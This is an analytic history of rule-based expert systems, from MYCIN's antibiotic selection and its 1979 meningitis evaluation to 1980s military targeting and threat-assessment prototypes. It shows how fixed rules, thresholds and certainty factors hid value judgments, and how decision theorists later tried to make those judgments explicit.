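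Other criticism of the model concerned probability. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, examined the assumptions needed to give certainty factors a meaning in probability theory. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later recommended belief networks, which link uncertain facts in a similar way but obey the laws of probability. They argued that these networks overcome many of the model's limitations. However, a belief network would not by itself have solved the problem of the burn rule, because someone who entered the rule's number as a probability would have carried the extra weight for danger into the new model.

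### Choosing drugs in 1974

Once MYCIN had its list of organisms, it looked up the drugs for each. For Pseudomonas, its table gave colistin, polymyxin and gentamicin at 0.96 each, carbenicillin at 0.65 and sulfisoxazole at 0.64. These numbers, which came from Stanford's microbiology laboratory, are ordinary probabilities that a Pseudomonas sample from Stanford Hospital will be sensitive to the drug in a laboratory test. Shortliffe notes that another hospital could easily substitute its own figures, and MYCIN replaced the Stanford figures whenever the laboratory had tested the patient's organism.

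The program then compared the drugs by three criteria:

1. the probability that the organism is sensitive to the drug, with differences of up to 0.05 counting as a tie;
2. whether the patient is already taking the drug;
3. the drug's relative efficacy, which the specialists had scored from 1 to 10.

For the patient in the sample printout, three drugs tie at 0.96. Gentamicin has a higher efficacy score than the other two, so it becomes the first choice against Pseudomonas.

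The efficacy score combined a drug's benefits and harms, including whether it kills bacteria or only stops their growth and how often it causes allergies. A specialist who gave a drug 7 had therefore decided how much killing power would make up for a higher risk of allergy, but the program stored only the score. A doctor with an unusually allergy-prone patient could not separate the allergy risk from the rest of the score, although MYCIN had separate rules for the patient's known allergies.

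The 0.05 margin determined how much sensitivity MYCIN would give up for a higher efficacy score. Suppose drug A works against 96% of strains and has an efficacy score of 6, while drug B works against 92% and has a score of 7 (invented figures). MYCIN treats the difference in sensitivity as a tie and ranks B first, so one point of efficacy outweighs four more patients in a hundred getting a drug that their organism resists. But if B worked against 90% of strains, MYCIN would rank A first even if B scored 10 and A scored 1.

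The margin can also lead to circular preferences. Suppose a drug C works against 88% of strains and has an efficacy score of 8. B beats A and C beats B, because each pair ties on sensitivity and the higher score wins. But A beats C, because its sensitivity is 8 points higher. No utilities for the three drugs could produce these comparisons. A program can still return a drug by following some convention, such as comparing every drug with the one that has the highest sensitivity. A convention with no medical basis then determines the treatment.

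Shortliffe explains the preference for a drug that the patient was already taking by comparing MYCIN to a human consultant, who does not insist on a change if the doctor has already started a drug that may work. This can spare the patient an unnecessary switch. It also spares the doctor a correction, which mattered because the team wanted doctors to accept the program. The rule does not specify how much effectiveness the patient may lose for either benefit.

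MYCIN also tried to reduce the number of drugs it recommended. If the first-choice drug for one organism was a close second choice for another, the program used it for both. It then applied rules to screen out unsuitable drugs. One rule rejected five drugs for meningitis, including erythromycin and vancomycin. If a rule rejected a first choice, the program ranked the drugs again. It could still recommend a mildly contraindicated drug if everything else strongly favoured it.

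Under one screening rule, MYCIN was to reserve gentamicin for infections with the bacteria Pseudomonas, Serratia or Hafnia, for what Shortliffe calls "ecological considerations". Bacteria can become resistant to a drug that doctors use widely, so holding gentamicin back protects future patients. The rule made an exception for a patient "so sick" that using a related drug while waiting for laboratory results was too risky. The exception thus depended on how sick a patient had to be before their interests came ahead of those of future patients. The patient in the sample printout had Pseudomonas, so the rule allowed gentamicin without the exception.

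Shortliffe called the procedure for choosing drugs "somewhat arbitrary" and said it was under revision. MYCIN also compared drugs in program code instead of rules, and it could explain only its rules. A doctor could therefore ask why the program had listed an organism as a possible cause, but could not get the same sort of answer about why it had ranked one drug above another.

### What the tetracycline rule leaves out

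When MYCIN displayed a rule, the reasons for it might be missing. One screening rule, in Clancey's wording, is "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The drug binds to growing bones and teeth and can permanently blacken the teeth, but the rule includes neither this process nor its social consequences. Clancey found that physicians, too, often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct. He thought experts could safely skip such steps in the reasoning in ordinary practice because those steps generally stay the same from case to case.

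Clancey thought an explanation for students could stop at discoloured teeth, since nobody needs to ask why people don't want black teeth. That seems right for teaching, but a doctor treating a seven-year-old with a severe infection needs to know more, because the family may well accept the damage to the child's teeth if the alternatives are unlikely to work. MYCIN's version of the rule has a certainty factor of 0.8 against the drug, whereas the rule about drugs for meningitis has the maximum of 1. The difference may reflect how bad each outcome is, how likely it is, or how sure the specialist was of the rule. Decision theorists later analysed a MYCIN rule by giving such considerations separate probabilities and utilities.

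### The revised algorithm

By 1977 Clancey had replaced the procedure for choosing drugs with a three-step algorithm. The old procedure had no general way to reconcile the goal of giving the best drug for each organism with the goal of giving as few drugs as possible. The team had patched it for one special case after another until, Clancey recalls in *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm*, they were losing track of how any change would affect the output.

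First, it ranked the drugs for each organism as first, second or third choices, taking into account sensitivity, toxicity, current treatment and the wish to hold some drugs in reserve. Next, it proposed combinations in a fixed order, of which Clancey gives the beginning:

1. one first-choice drug;
2. two first-choice drugs;
3. a first-choice drug with a second-choice drug;
4. a first-choice drug with a third-choice drug.

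Finally, MYCIN tested each proposed drug combination. The drugs had to cover all the "most likely" organisms, belong to different drug classes, and suit the patient's age, allergies and other conditions. The first combination to pass all three tests became the recommendation.

Sensitivity could affect a drug's rank, but once drugs were ranked, the size of the difference in their chances of working had no further effect on the recommendation. Suppose an infection is due to one of two organisms, and a single drug is a first choice for both, with an 85% chance of working against either. Two other first-choice drugs, taken together, have a 97% chance (all figures invented). The algorithm recommends the single drug because it comes first in the order. This is the better choice only if the harm from a second drug is at least 12% as bad as a failed treatment. If the pair offered a gain of 30 percentage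 points instead of 12, the harm would have to be at least 30% as bad, but the algorithm would still recommend the single drug as long as the ranks stayed the same.

The first four options also leave out a single second-choice drug. When no first-choice drug covers every organism, the algorithm would therefore propose a first-choice drug with a third-choice one before a second-choice drug that covered every organism alone. Some doctors might prefer this, but the team's stated aim was to keep the number of drugs down.

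Clancey explains that MYCIN could leave less likely organisms untreated when covering them would take three or more drugs. In an example with invented figures, a patient needs two drugs for the most likely organisms. There is also an 8% chance of another organism, which neither drug would stop and which kills half of patients who do not get the right treatment. A third drug would prevent these deaths but seriously damage the kidneys of 3% of the patients who took it. Out of 100 such patients, it would save four and damage the kidneys of three. A doctor who considers kidney damage 30% as bad as death should give the third drug whenever the probability of the organism is above 1.8% (0.03 × 0.3, divided by 0.5), but MYCIN would leave it out even at 8%.

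Suppose instead that the third organism kills only two of every 100 untreated patients. The threshold rises to 45%, and MYCIN correctly leaves the drug out. The algorithm handles both patients the same way because it sorts organisms by likelihood, not by harm. To have the deadly organism treated, a rule writer would have to raise its certainty factor until it counted as "most likely". Rule writers therefore had a reason to include an organism's danger in its certainty factor, which may be why the extra weight for Pseudomonas was useful.

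### Why the team avoided explicit weights

The team had considered two mathematical alternatives, Bayesian analysis and an evaluation polynomial. An evaluation polynomial scores each drug combination by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding the results. For example, it might add points for effectiveness and deduct some for each extra drug. Clancey says the team decided against both alternatives because they wanted judgments that physicians could provide and would find familiar.

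This allowed the new version to explain its drug choices. In one printed session, a doctor proposes ampicillin and gentamicin in place of MYCIN's chloramphenicol and gentamicin. The program's output lists the doctor's pair as a first and a third choice, and its own as a first and a second. The doctor can see that the problem is gentamicin's low rank against one organism, Klebsiella, when it is not combined with chloramphenicol. The output does not show how much less likely the doctor's pair is to work. Chloramphenicol can in rare cases destroy a patient's bone marrow, and a doctor avoiding it for that reason would not learn how much the ranking had allowed for the risk. Clancey expected doctors who disagreed with the program's criteria to reject its advice.

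The team's reason for avoiding formulas applies less well to the order of drug combinations. Clancey reports that the medical experts had supplied an unstructured list of factors, had not ranked them, and "were not sure how conflicting constraints should be resolved". The team therefore imposed a framework, as he puts it, for writing down the physicians' judgments. Physicians could recognize each factor in it, such as toxicity or the number of drugs. But the rule that one first-choice drug always ranks above two was part of the answer to a question the experts had left open. A polynomial would have required someone to state how many points to deduct for an extra drug, and the specialists could have argued about that number. Mostow and Swartout later tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind the algorithm.

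### The meningitis evaluation

The philosopher Patrick Suppes, who was on Shortliffe's thesis committee, pressed the team to say whether they were modelling how expert physicians think or how they ought to think. They answered that they were doing neither. They wanted a program that doctors could understand and that made decisions comparable to those of experts. This goal made it natural to test MYCIN by asking experts to rate its advice.

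Yu and colleagues published the best-known of these tests in 1979. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from the records of a county hospital. Five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries that the researchers used to run MYCIN. The treatment the patients had actually received served as the tenth set of prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions then wrote their own recommendation for each case and rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. They did not know who had written each prescription or that one prescriber was a program.

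| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority (of 10) | Cases with a treatable organism missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
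| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received the highest rating, while the five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. The differences among the ten prescribers as a group were statistically significant (p < 0.01), but MYCIN was only two ratings out of 80 ahead of the best specialist. Yu and colleagues call the small number of cases the main limitation of their study. The study is still good evidence that a rule-based program could prescribe about as well as specialists, as judged by other specialists.

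MYCIN's advice did not get majority approval from the evaluators in three cases. In all three, MYCIN had prescribed penicillin alone, while at least half of the evaluators wanted two drugs. In one of these cases, four evaluators also chose penicillin alone, and the other four added chloramphenicol until the laboratory had identified the organism. An algorithm that ranks one first-choice drug above any pair would probably err toward prescribing too few drugs. But three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the evaluators may have disagreed with MYCIN about the probable organisms rather than the disadvantages of adding a second drug.

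The hospital's own doctors, by contrast, gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. Yet a majority of the evaluators found the doctors' treatment acceptable in seven cases, the same number as for MYCIN. The evaluators evidently counted both sparing and generous prescribing as an "acceptable alternative". A high rating therefore does not show that MYCIN struck the right balance between missing an organism and giving too many drugs.

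The study's other measure, whether the treatment would work against the organism the laboratory eventually found, counts only one of these errors. A doctor who gave every patient four drugs might get a perfect score. Yu and colleagues give this as their reason for also using expert ratings. They consider overprescribing not always undesirable, because a doctor can stop the unnecessary drugs later, but they think a good strategy limits the number of drugs to reduce toxic effects and further infections.

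The evaluators came from outside Stanford, so their approval counts against the idea that MYCIN's weights were the sort of local peculiarity that Aikins feared. If they had been, the evaluators should have rejected more of MYCIN's advice than of their colleagues'. But specialists across a country can share a view that their patients do not. Suppose that all eight evaluators, like the specialists who helped build MYCIN, gave little weight to the hearing loss that gentamicin can cause. They would approve prescriptions that a musician might refuse, and the more uniformly they held this view, the higher the program's rating would be. To detect this, the researchers would have had to ask for the probabilities of each organism and side effect separately from the recommendations, and to ask patients how they valued the outcomes.

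Data on patient outcomes might also have exposed a poor balance, but none existed. The team had intended to test MYCIN on hospital wards. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the 1984 book, they never did, and they stopped work on the program's knowledge of infectious diseases in 1978.

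## Rule-based aids for targeting and threat assessment, 1980 to 1991

The US armed forces paid for several expert systems in the 1980s that, like MYCIN, had to recommend actions based on uncertain evidence. An artillery officer who receives a report of an enemy battery does not know whether the battery is still there, and a pilot whose radar picks up a missile site may be seeing one that was already on the map. TATR and BATTLE recommended which targets to attack. Two other programs, a route planner for pilots and a ship identification system, mainly interpreted the reports. All four were prototypes, unlike the operational air defence systems involved in the later Patriot shootdowns.

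### TATR and the choice of airfields

RAND, a research organization that advises the US military, built TATR to help Air Force officers called targeteers decide which enemy airfields to attack. Callero, Gorlin and colleagues wrote in *Toward an Expert Aid for Tactical Air Targeting* (1981) that one reason for building an expert system was that targeting had no standard approach. The team therefore had no agreed policy to copy, and worked out the rules in repeated discussions with experienced targeteers.

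Callero, Waterman and Kipps (1984), in *TATR*, describe the final version. It makes a plan in four steps:

1. It rates each target on each airfield, such as a fuel store or a hangar, as excellent, very good, good or unrecommended.
2. For each recommended target, it finds the aircraft and weapons that should achieve a set level of damage with the fewest expected losses.
3. It estimates how many enemy sorties (flights by single aircraft) the attacks would prevent.
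4. It lists the airfields in order of sorties prevented, and the targeteer then edits the list.

One rule rates aircraft parked in the open as a target by their share of all aircraft at the airfield. They are an excellent target above 25%, very good above 20%, good above 15%, and otherwise unrecommended. Callero and colleagues do not explain these percentages. Because the rule uses a share instead of a number, 6 aircraft in the open out of 20 would get the top rating, while 20 out of 150 would get the lowest.

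TATR took losses to its own side into account only in the second step, when it looked for the way to achieve the required damage, 70% by default, with the lowest expected aircraft losses. It did not weigh the damage against those losses. The figures below, from a printed planning session, show the difference. They cover two days, with the expected losses for each target added together.

| Attack | Enemy sorties prevented | Expected aircraft lost |
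|---|---|---|
| Airfield 1, five targets | 402 | 1.44 |
| Airfield 1, three targets | 387 | 1.04 |
| Airfield 3, three targets | 18 | 1.44 |
| Airfield 3, one target | 18 | 0.66 |

TATR's own plan consisted of the first and third attacks, which have the same expected losses although one prevents 22 times as many sorties as the other. The user replaced them with the second and fourth. At airfield 1, the user dropped two targets and chose a different type of aircraft for one of the other three. This change prevents 15 fewer sorties but saves 0.40 of an aircraft, which makes sense only if an aircraft is worth at least 37.5 enemy sorties. Attacking airfield 3, rather than leaving it alone, loses 0.66 of an aircraft to prevent 18 sorties, which makes sense only if an aircraft is worth at most 27. No single exchange rate fits both choices. The session is weak evidence about any real officer's values,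 because it was a demonstration and the stated reason for the change at airfield 1 was to use a smaller force. But neither the user nor the program had to state an exchange rate, so nothing in the session drew attention to the conflict.

TATR valued targets mostly by how many enemy sorties an attack would prevent. It counted every sortie equally, whatever the type of aircraft, although its database gave the Flogger a relative value of 1.8 and the Farmer 1.0. By those values, preventing 60 Flogger sorties is worth more than preventing 100 Farmer sorties (108 against 100), but TATR would rank preventing the Farmer sorties first. Callero and colleagues expected targeteers to reorder the list in such cases. They do not include harm to civilians near an airfield among the factors they list for rating a target.

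The program kept its rules in two files. The user file held the attack objective, the desired damage and other settings that targeteers could change freely. The policy file held orders from higher authorities, such as political limits on targets and restrictions on the use of particular aircraft. Targeteers were not allowed to change the policy file, but the program let users edit any rule, so its protection depended on targeteers following procedure.

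Selected targeteers used TATR during its development, and their comments shaped later versions. The 1984 report contains no formal evaluation. The program left out escort aircraft and attacks on air defences, and Callero and colleagues said it would need both before operational use.

### BATTLE and the value of a target

James Slagle, Henry Hamburger and others at the Naval Research Laboratory developed BATTLE to assign Marine Corps weapons to targets. TATR's users chose an objective and its rules determined which targets served it, whereas BATTLE's users typed in a value for each target. In a sample session in the contractor JAYCOR's report *Knowledge Engineering for the Marine Artillery Consultant Decision Aid* (1985), the user enters a target made up of two kinds of enemy artillery and gives it a "potential target value" of 65.

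The rules supplied the other half of the calculation, a numerical estimate of how effective a weapon would be against a target. According to *An expert system for a resource allocation problem*, a specialist built a network in advance that computed this estimate from facts about the weapon and the target. If the program lacked a fact, it chose its next question by weighing how much the answer would probably matter against how hard it would be to get. It then searched for the assignment of weapons to targets that would, on average, most reduce the targets' total value. *Decision support system for fire support command and control* reports that this search finds the best plan overall. JAYCOR later added a time limit, after which the program gave the best plan it had found.

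An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the typed values. Target A is an enemy gun battery, and the report of its position has a 90% chance of being right. Target B is an enemy unit building a bridge across a river, and the report of its position has a 50% chance of being right. A heavy weapon destroys whatever is at the reported position 80% of the time, and a light one 40% of the time. At first the battery is shelling the commander's infantry, and both targets are worth 60. After the infantry withdraws, the battery's value falls to 30 and the bridging unit's rises to 90.

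| Assignment | Average value destroyed, A = 60 and B = 60 | Average value destroyed, A = 30 and B = 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy at A, light at B | 55.2 | 39.6 |
| Light at A, heavy at B | 45.6 | 46.8 |
| Both at A | 47.5 | 23.8 |
| Both at B | 26.4 | 39.6 |

The best plan changes from the first row to the second, although the probabilities are the same. The heavy weapon should go to B once B is worth more than 1.8 times as much as A.

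BATTLE's stated objective does not include losses on the Marines' own side, and the printed session, which JAYCOR shortened, includes no question about the value of a friendly gun. If firing has no downside, any target with some value and some chance of being there justifies a shell, so the action threshold is zero. Suppose the vehicles at B are friendly whenever the report about B is wrong, and that losing them would be as bad as destroying a target worth 100 would be good. Firing the heavy weapon at B then has an average value of 0.8 × (0.5 × 90 − 0.5 × 100) = −4, so both weapons should fire at A. A program that counted only the value of enemy targets would still fire the heavy weapon at B. The specialist who built the network could have lowered the effectiveness number to allow for such dangers, but that would have hidden a value judgment inside a number that looks factual, as MYCIN's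 certainty factors did.

The effectiveness numbers could also be wrong because of programming errors. In MAC, a related artillery program, JAYCOR's programmers changed a formula without updating its tables, so one exponent stayed above 80, far higher than it should have been. JAYCOR asked Marines and laboratory staff for comments on both programs and changed features they disliked, but its report gives no measurements of whether the recommendations were good.

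### When conflicting reports justify a delay

The Air Force prototype helped a pilot who learned of an anti-aircraft site during a flight. *An Application of Non-Monotonic Probabilistic Reasoning to Air Force Threat Correlation* (Laskey and Cohen, 2013; an online reissue of a paper from the 1980s) describes a case in which intelligence has located one site before take-off and radar then detects one somewhere else. There may be one site with an error in its reported positions, one site that has moved, or two sites.

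The program represents evidence with belief functions, which resemble probabilities but can leave some belief uncommitted. For example, it assigns 0.7 to "same site" because earlier intelligence was probably too thorough to miss a site, and leaves the other 0.3 uncommitted. When it combines all the evidence, some of the belief may contradict all three explanations. In the main example, the positions are too far apart for a site that hasn't moved, a site is unlikely to have moved that far, and intelligence is unlikely to have missed a second site. The program measures this conflict at about 0.4.

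If conflict is above 0.25, the program looks for a reason to give one of the reports less weight. Each possible reason has one or more tests, and each test has a cost. The program picks the test with the largest possible reduction in conflict per unit of cost. Here it tests for electronic jamming and, after the result, gives less weight to the radar report. Conflict falls to just below 0.25, and the program stops testing. If no test is worth its cost, it gives less weight to all the evidence instead. It then compares the candidate routes.

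Gorry's 1967 diagnostic program requested a test when the expected reduction in losses exceeded the test's cost. Laskey and Cohen's program instead counts a reduction in conflict as the benefit of a test, whether or not the result could change the route. If every candidate route avoids both positions, a test only delays the pilot, but the program will still run it when conflict is high enough.

The program can also skip a test that matters. In one variation, the two positions are closer together and conflict is only 0.17, so the program does no testing. It assigns 0.43 to a moved site, 0.15 to an unmoved one and 0.09 to two sites, and leaves 0.33 uncommitted. The original position is still dangerous unless the site has moved, so the chance of danger there is between 24% and 57%. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of losing the aircraft is 15% when passing a live site and 6%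 on the alternative route, which has other defences. The pilot should then avoid the original position if the chance of a live site there is above 40%. This threshold is within the range, so a test might change the best route.

Unlike a cut-off on the probability of a threat, a cut-off of 0.25 therefore cannot be converted into a ratio between the costs of a missed threat and a false alarm. Lowering it would cause more delay, and raising it would let more contradictory reports through. To justify one level for all flights, a designer would have to assume that a given amount of conflict always makes a test about equally useful, and that delay always does about the same harm. Neither assumption is likely to hold, since a minute's delay matters more to a pilot near the missile site than to one far away. Laskey and Cohen present a small prototype and a worked example with two variations, whose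 results they consider intuitive, but they report no trials with pilots.

### Attitude to risk in a ship identification system

RUM was a general reasoning program that General Electric developed with military funding. In *Using T-norm Based Uncertainty Calculi in a Naval Situation Assessment Application*, also a reissue of a 1980s paper, Bonissone (2013) describes its use in a simulated naval encounter. About forty rules combine sensor reports and classify each vessel. Under one rule, an object that radar first detects within about 20 miles is most likely a submarine, presumably because it has just surfaced.

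RUM gives each conclusion a lower and an upper limit of certainty, and offers five formulas for combining the conditions of a rule. Bonissone says the choice should depend on the decision maker's attitude toward risk. For two conditions with certainties a and b, three of the formulas are:

- the larger of 0 and a + b − 1, which he calls conservative;
- a × b;
- the smaller of a and b, which is the least conservative.

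With certainties of 0.7 and 0.8, these three formulas give 0.50, 0.56 and 0.70. If the rule itself has a strength of 0.9 and the program applies the same formula again, the conclusion has a certainty of 0.40, 0.50 or 0.70. A captain who acts above 0.6 would respond only with the third formula.

This differs from risk attitude in decision theory, which is a matter of preference alone. If the certainties are probabilities, each of the three formulas assumes something different about the conditions: that they occur together as seldom as possible, that they are independent, or that they overlap as much as possible. Reports could help settle which is true. Choosing by attitude to risk lets a preference change the program's estimate of what is out there. It is also unclear which choice is cautious. The "conservative" formula produces fewer false alarms but misses more submarines, so a captain who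 fears a torpedo would probably consider it reckless.

The rules' cut-offs also presuppose some balance between missed submarines and false alarms. Extending the 20-mile limit to 30 would catch more submarines but raise more false alarms. Users could also set a threshold that a rule's context had to meet before RUM considered the rule. A high threshold saves time, but on a submarine rule it also means accepting a greater chance of missing a submarine. When time was short, RUM could update only the conclusions needed to answer the current question, so a captain who asked about one ship might not get updated conclusions about another.

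In the published test, a cruiser faced two vessels, and RUM correctly identified one as a merchant ship with a certainty between 0.69 and 1. The upper limit on the certainty that this vessel was a submarine was 0.2. If missing a submarine is nine times as bad as taking a needless precaution, a precaution is justified when the probability of a submarine exceeds 10%, so the cruiser might have needed to take one even though the vessel was more likely a merchant ship. The test did not include this decision, because it covered tracking and classification but not the vessel's intent or the threat it posed. Bonissone calls the test "certainly not a complex one". He adds that a military project to assist pilots was using RUM in scenarios with up to twenty vehicles, but gives no results.

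### Changing orders and deliberate deception

Target values depend on the commander's aim, which can change within hours. A bridge that is worth destroying while the enemy might cross it becomes worth protecting if the commander decides to cross it himself. TATR's users could choose between cutting enemy sorties for days, suppressing them for hours, and destroying an airfield's ability to perform special tasks, such as launching nuclear weapons. The program updated its estimates of damage and repairs daily, but the objective changed only when a user changed it. BATTLE's value of 65 likewise depended on the user. An officer with an up-to-date map could therefore still have a plan based on the previous day's priorities.

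An opponent can also learn a fixed rule and exploit it. RUM's merchant ship was near a shipping lane, travelled at 9 to 14 miles an hour, and made no attempt to dodge the cruiser's radar. A hostile ship could do the same. In an invented example, 10% of ships in an area are hostile, and 90% of merchant ships but only 5% of hostile ones behave this way. A ship that fits the pattern then has a 0.6% chance of being hostile. If the opponent learns the rule and 60% of hostile ships imitate merchant traffic, the chance rises to 6.9%. Before the deception, leaving such ships alone was the right policy as long as missing a hostile ship was no more than 162 times as bad as challenging a merchant one. Afterward, the limit is 13.5 times. A captain who considers a miss 50 times as bad should now challenge ships that he was previously right to leave alone.

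## How decision theorists recovered the values implied by rules, 1986 to 1991

MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight has no figure for how likely the drug is to stain a child's teeth, or for how much that would matter. Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1986), in *Using Decision Theory to Justify Heuristics*, proposed a way to fill such gaps. They used decision theory to evaluate one of MYCIN's rules, and a computer tool to calculate and plot the results. They thought this would help the engineers who write rules and let expert systems justify their advice better.

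### Checking one rule at a time

The tetracycline rule illustrates this kind of analysis, using invented figures. Suppose a seven-year-old has an infection that tetracycline cures in 90% of cases, but the drug stains the teeth of 30% of children this age. Another drug doesn't stain teeth but may be less effective. If a cure is worth 1, a failed treatment 0, and stained teeth subtract 0.1, tetracycline has an expected utility of 0.90 − 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.87. The other drug's expected utility is simply its cure rate, so the doctor should follow the rule if that rate is above 87% and ignore it if the rate is lower.

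People will disagree most about the 0.1, so an analyst might leave it unspecified and calculate how large it must be for the rule to be right. This minimum is the difference in cure rates divided by the chance of staining, and the table gives it as a percentage of the harm of a failed treatment.

| Cure rate of the other drug | Minimum harm of staining, if 30% of children are affected | Minimum harm of staining, if 10% are affected |
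|---|---|---|
| 88% | 7% | 20% |
| 85% | 17% | 50% |
| 80% | 33% | 100% |
| 60% | 100% | 300% |

If a failed treatment means another week of tablets, many families would consider permanent stains several times worse, and the rule is right almost everywhere in the table. If it means death from meningitis, even the lowest figure is hard to accept, because parents who considered staining 7% as bad as death would accept a 7% chance of losing the child to avoid certain staining. So the rule needs a condition about the severity of the infection, which it lacks.

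The age limit depends on the same numbers. Suppose the chance of staining falls as a child gets older, and a family considers staining a tenth as bad as a failed treatment. An alternative with an 88% cure rate is then better if the chance of staining is above 20%. With an 85% cure rate, it is better only if the chance is above 50%. The age limit should therefore be lower when the alternative is less effective, but the rule uses the same age in every case.

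For some infections, avoiding tetracycline in children does very little harm. Shortliffe reproduces a MYCIN rule that ranks five drugs for the bacterium Bacteroides: clindamycin and chloramphenicol at 0.99, erythromycin at 0.57, tetracycline at 0.28 and carbenicillin at 0.27. A child who can take any of the first three loses nothing if the doctor avoids tetracycline. A specialist who had mostly seen such cases could reasonably write the rule against tetracycline without considering how bad stained teeth are.

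An analysis of this kind needs probabilities from outside the program, because MYCIN's certainty factors are a poor substitute. Certainty factors measure changes in belief, and Henrion and colleagues point out that using them to choose treatments in effect treated all infections as equally common beforehand. Suppose two organisms fit a patient's symptoms equally well, one is 50 times as common as the other, and MYCIN has a rule to treat the rare one. An analyst who gave each organism a probability of 50% would infer from the rule that the treatment's benefit is at least as great as its harm. The correct probability for the rare organism is about 2%, so the benefit must be at least 50 times the harm.

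The useful result is the range of utilities for which a rule is right, because a doctor or a family can then say whether their own values fall within that range. An analyst does not justify a rule by adjusting the utilities until it comes out right.

### Whose values should the program hold?

Someone has to supply the ratio of staining to failed treatment. Keeney (1988), in *Value-driven expert systems for decision support*, argued that values are part of every decision, so every expert system intended to support decisions includes them at least implicitly. This holds only if "values" includes things like the satisficing program's limits on cost and delay, since a program may have no exchange rate between outcomes. Keeney also made a practical proposal that does not depend on this point. He wanted builders to address the values explicitly, using the principles of decision analysis, and to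 elicit them with the same general approach that knowledge engineers use for expert knowledge.

In such an interview, a decision analyst usually starts by asking what the person wants to achieve or avoid, such as a short illness, few side effects and a low bill, and finds a measure for each, such as days of fever. The analyst then asks about trade-offs, such as how many days of fever the person would accept to avoid a rash, and offers choices between sure outcomes and gambles to learn the person's attitude to risk. Finally, the analyst looks for answers that contradict one another and asks the person to reconsider them.

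Keeney's comparison is natural because knowledge engineers already know how to conduct long interviews and turn the answers into a program. But they usually interview specialists, who may be the wrong people to ask about values. A doctor learns from practice how often tetracycline stains teeth, but not how much a particular family would mind. If an engineer asked the doctor both questions, the resulting values would be explicit but not the patient's, as in the kidney failure program.

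Holtzman and Breese (1985), in *Exact Reasoning About Uncertainty*, had already insisted that a program's recommendations reflect the user's own preferences. They use the term "action axiom" for the principle a program follows to get from its model of a situation to a recommendation. This principle may be implicit, but they think a successful program needs an explicit one that its builders can present to the decision maker for approval. They choose maximizing expected utility, partly because of a result by the statistician Dennis Lindley. They take it to show that other ways of representing uncertainty can lead a program to recommend an action that is certain to leave the user worse off.

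Holtzman and Breese also argue that preferences determine which facts a program should consider. In their example, mileage and the choice between metric and English parts are both relevant to buying a car, but only mileage is important to a buyer who cares about fuel and does not plan to do any repairs. Someone who enjoys fixing engines would need a different model of the decision. They therefore see a fundamental flaw in most expert systems for decision support, which use models built in advance without reference to the decision maker's preferences. They make an exception for situations where one option is clearly better than the rest.

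Their own program, RACHEL, helped infertile couples choose a medical treatment. A consultation had three phases:

1. RACHEL selected one of several outline models of preferences, according to the main features of the couple's decision, and filled in the details for that couple.
2. It worked out the probabilities of the outcomes under each treatment.
3. It calculated a recommendation, and the couple could then change the model and calculate again.

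In 1978 Albert found it hard to imagine a simple way to put a patient's own values into an automated program. By 1985 someone had built such a program, RACHEL, but it was a pilot system, and Holtzman and Breese report no trial with patients. The couple's choices were also limited by the outline models, which the program's designer supplied. If none of the models had a place for, say, religious objections to a procedure, the couple would have to notice the gap and repair the model themselves.

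### Preferences among matching rules

In *A User Preference Guided Approach to Conflict Resolution in Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1986), White and Sykes proposed using the user's preferences to choose among rules when several match. This can be done in a program that already has hundreds of rules. In the clinic program, the preferences of a stable patient with a fever would determine whether the program gives the drug at once or orders a blood test first.

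Suppose patients who get the drug at once have a fever for three days on average and a 12% chance of a severe rash. Those who have the test first have a fever for four days and a 2% chance of a rash, because fewer of them end up taking the drug. The test is better for anyone who considers a rash worse than ten days of fever (one extra day of fever divided by the 0.10 reduction in the chance of a rash). A patient who says only that a rash is at least as bad as two weeks of fever has given the program enough information to order the test.

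The improvement is limited to options that some rule already proposes. If a rule excludes surgery for patients over 70, a healthy 75-year-old's strong preference for surgery does not restore that option. Preferences also should not affect rules that conclude facts. If one rule classifies an infection as viral and another as bacterial, a patient's dislike of antibiotics is no evidence for a virus. In *A Method for Integrating Utility Analysis into an Expert System* (2013), an online reissue of a 1991 paper, Thurston and Tian list a related program by Sykes and White, for designing data networks, among those that used utilities but did not account for uncertainty.

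Mostow and Swartout (1986), in *Towards Explicit Integration of Knowledge in Expert Systems*, analysed MYCIN's drug selection algorithm. To reconstruct the values behind such an algorithm, an analyst can look for penalties that would produce the same order of drug combinations. Suppose there are two organisms to treat, and the penalties are d for giving an extra drug, s for treating an organism with a second-choice drug, and t for treating it with a third-choice drug, where t is larger than s. The first four options on MYCIN's list then have these totals:

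- one first-choice drug: 0
- two first-choice drugs: d
- a first-choice and a second-choice drug: d + s
- a first-choice and a third-choice drug: d + t

Any positive penalties put the four options in MYCIN's order, so the list doesn't show how bad the team thought an extra drug was. The ranking of a single second-choice drug, which the list leaves out, narrows the penalties further. If that drug is the second choice for both organisms, its total penalty is 2s. The algorithm places it below a first-choice drug with a third-choice one, which is consistent only if d + t is less than 2s. Since t is larger than s, d must be smaller than s. The algorithm therefore implies that an extra drug is less bad than going from the first choice to the second for a single organism. Since the team wanted few drugs, the most likely explanation is that nobody had compared the two.

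### A fixed attitude to risk

A rule can match the user's view of every outcome and still give bad advice because it assumes the wrong attitude to uncertainty. In Thurston and Tian's example, from the design of mass-produced parts, an expert might write a rule that prefers a traditional design to an innovative one for long production runs because the innovative design's manufacturing cost is too uncertain. This rule suits a manufacturer who dislikes financial risk. They argue that programs with such rules work well for users who match the profile the expert had in mind but fail for atypical users.

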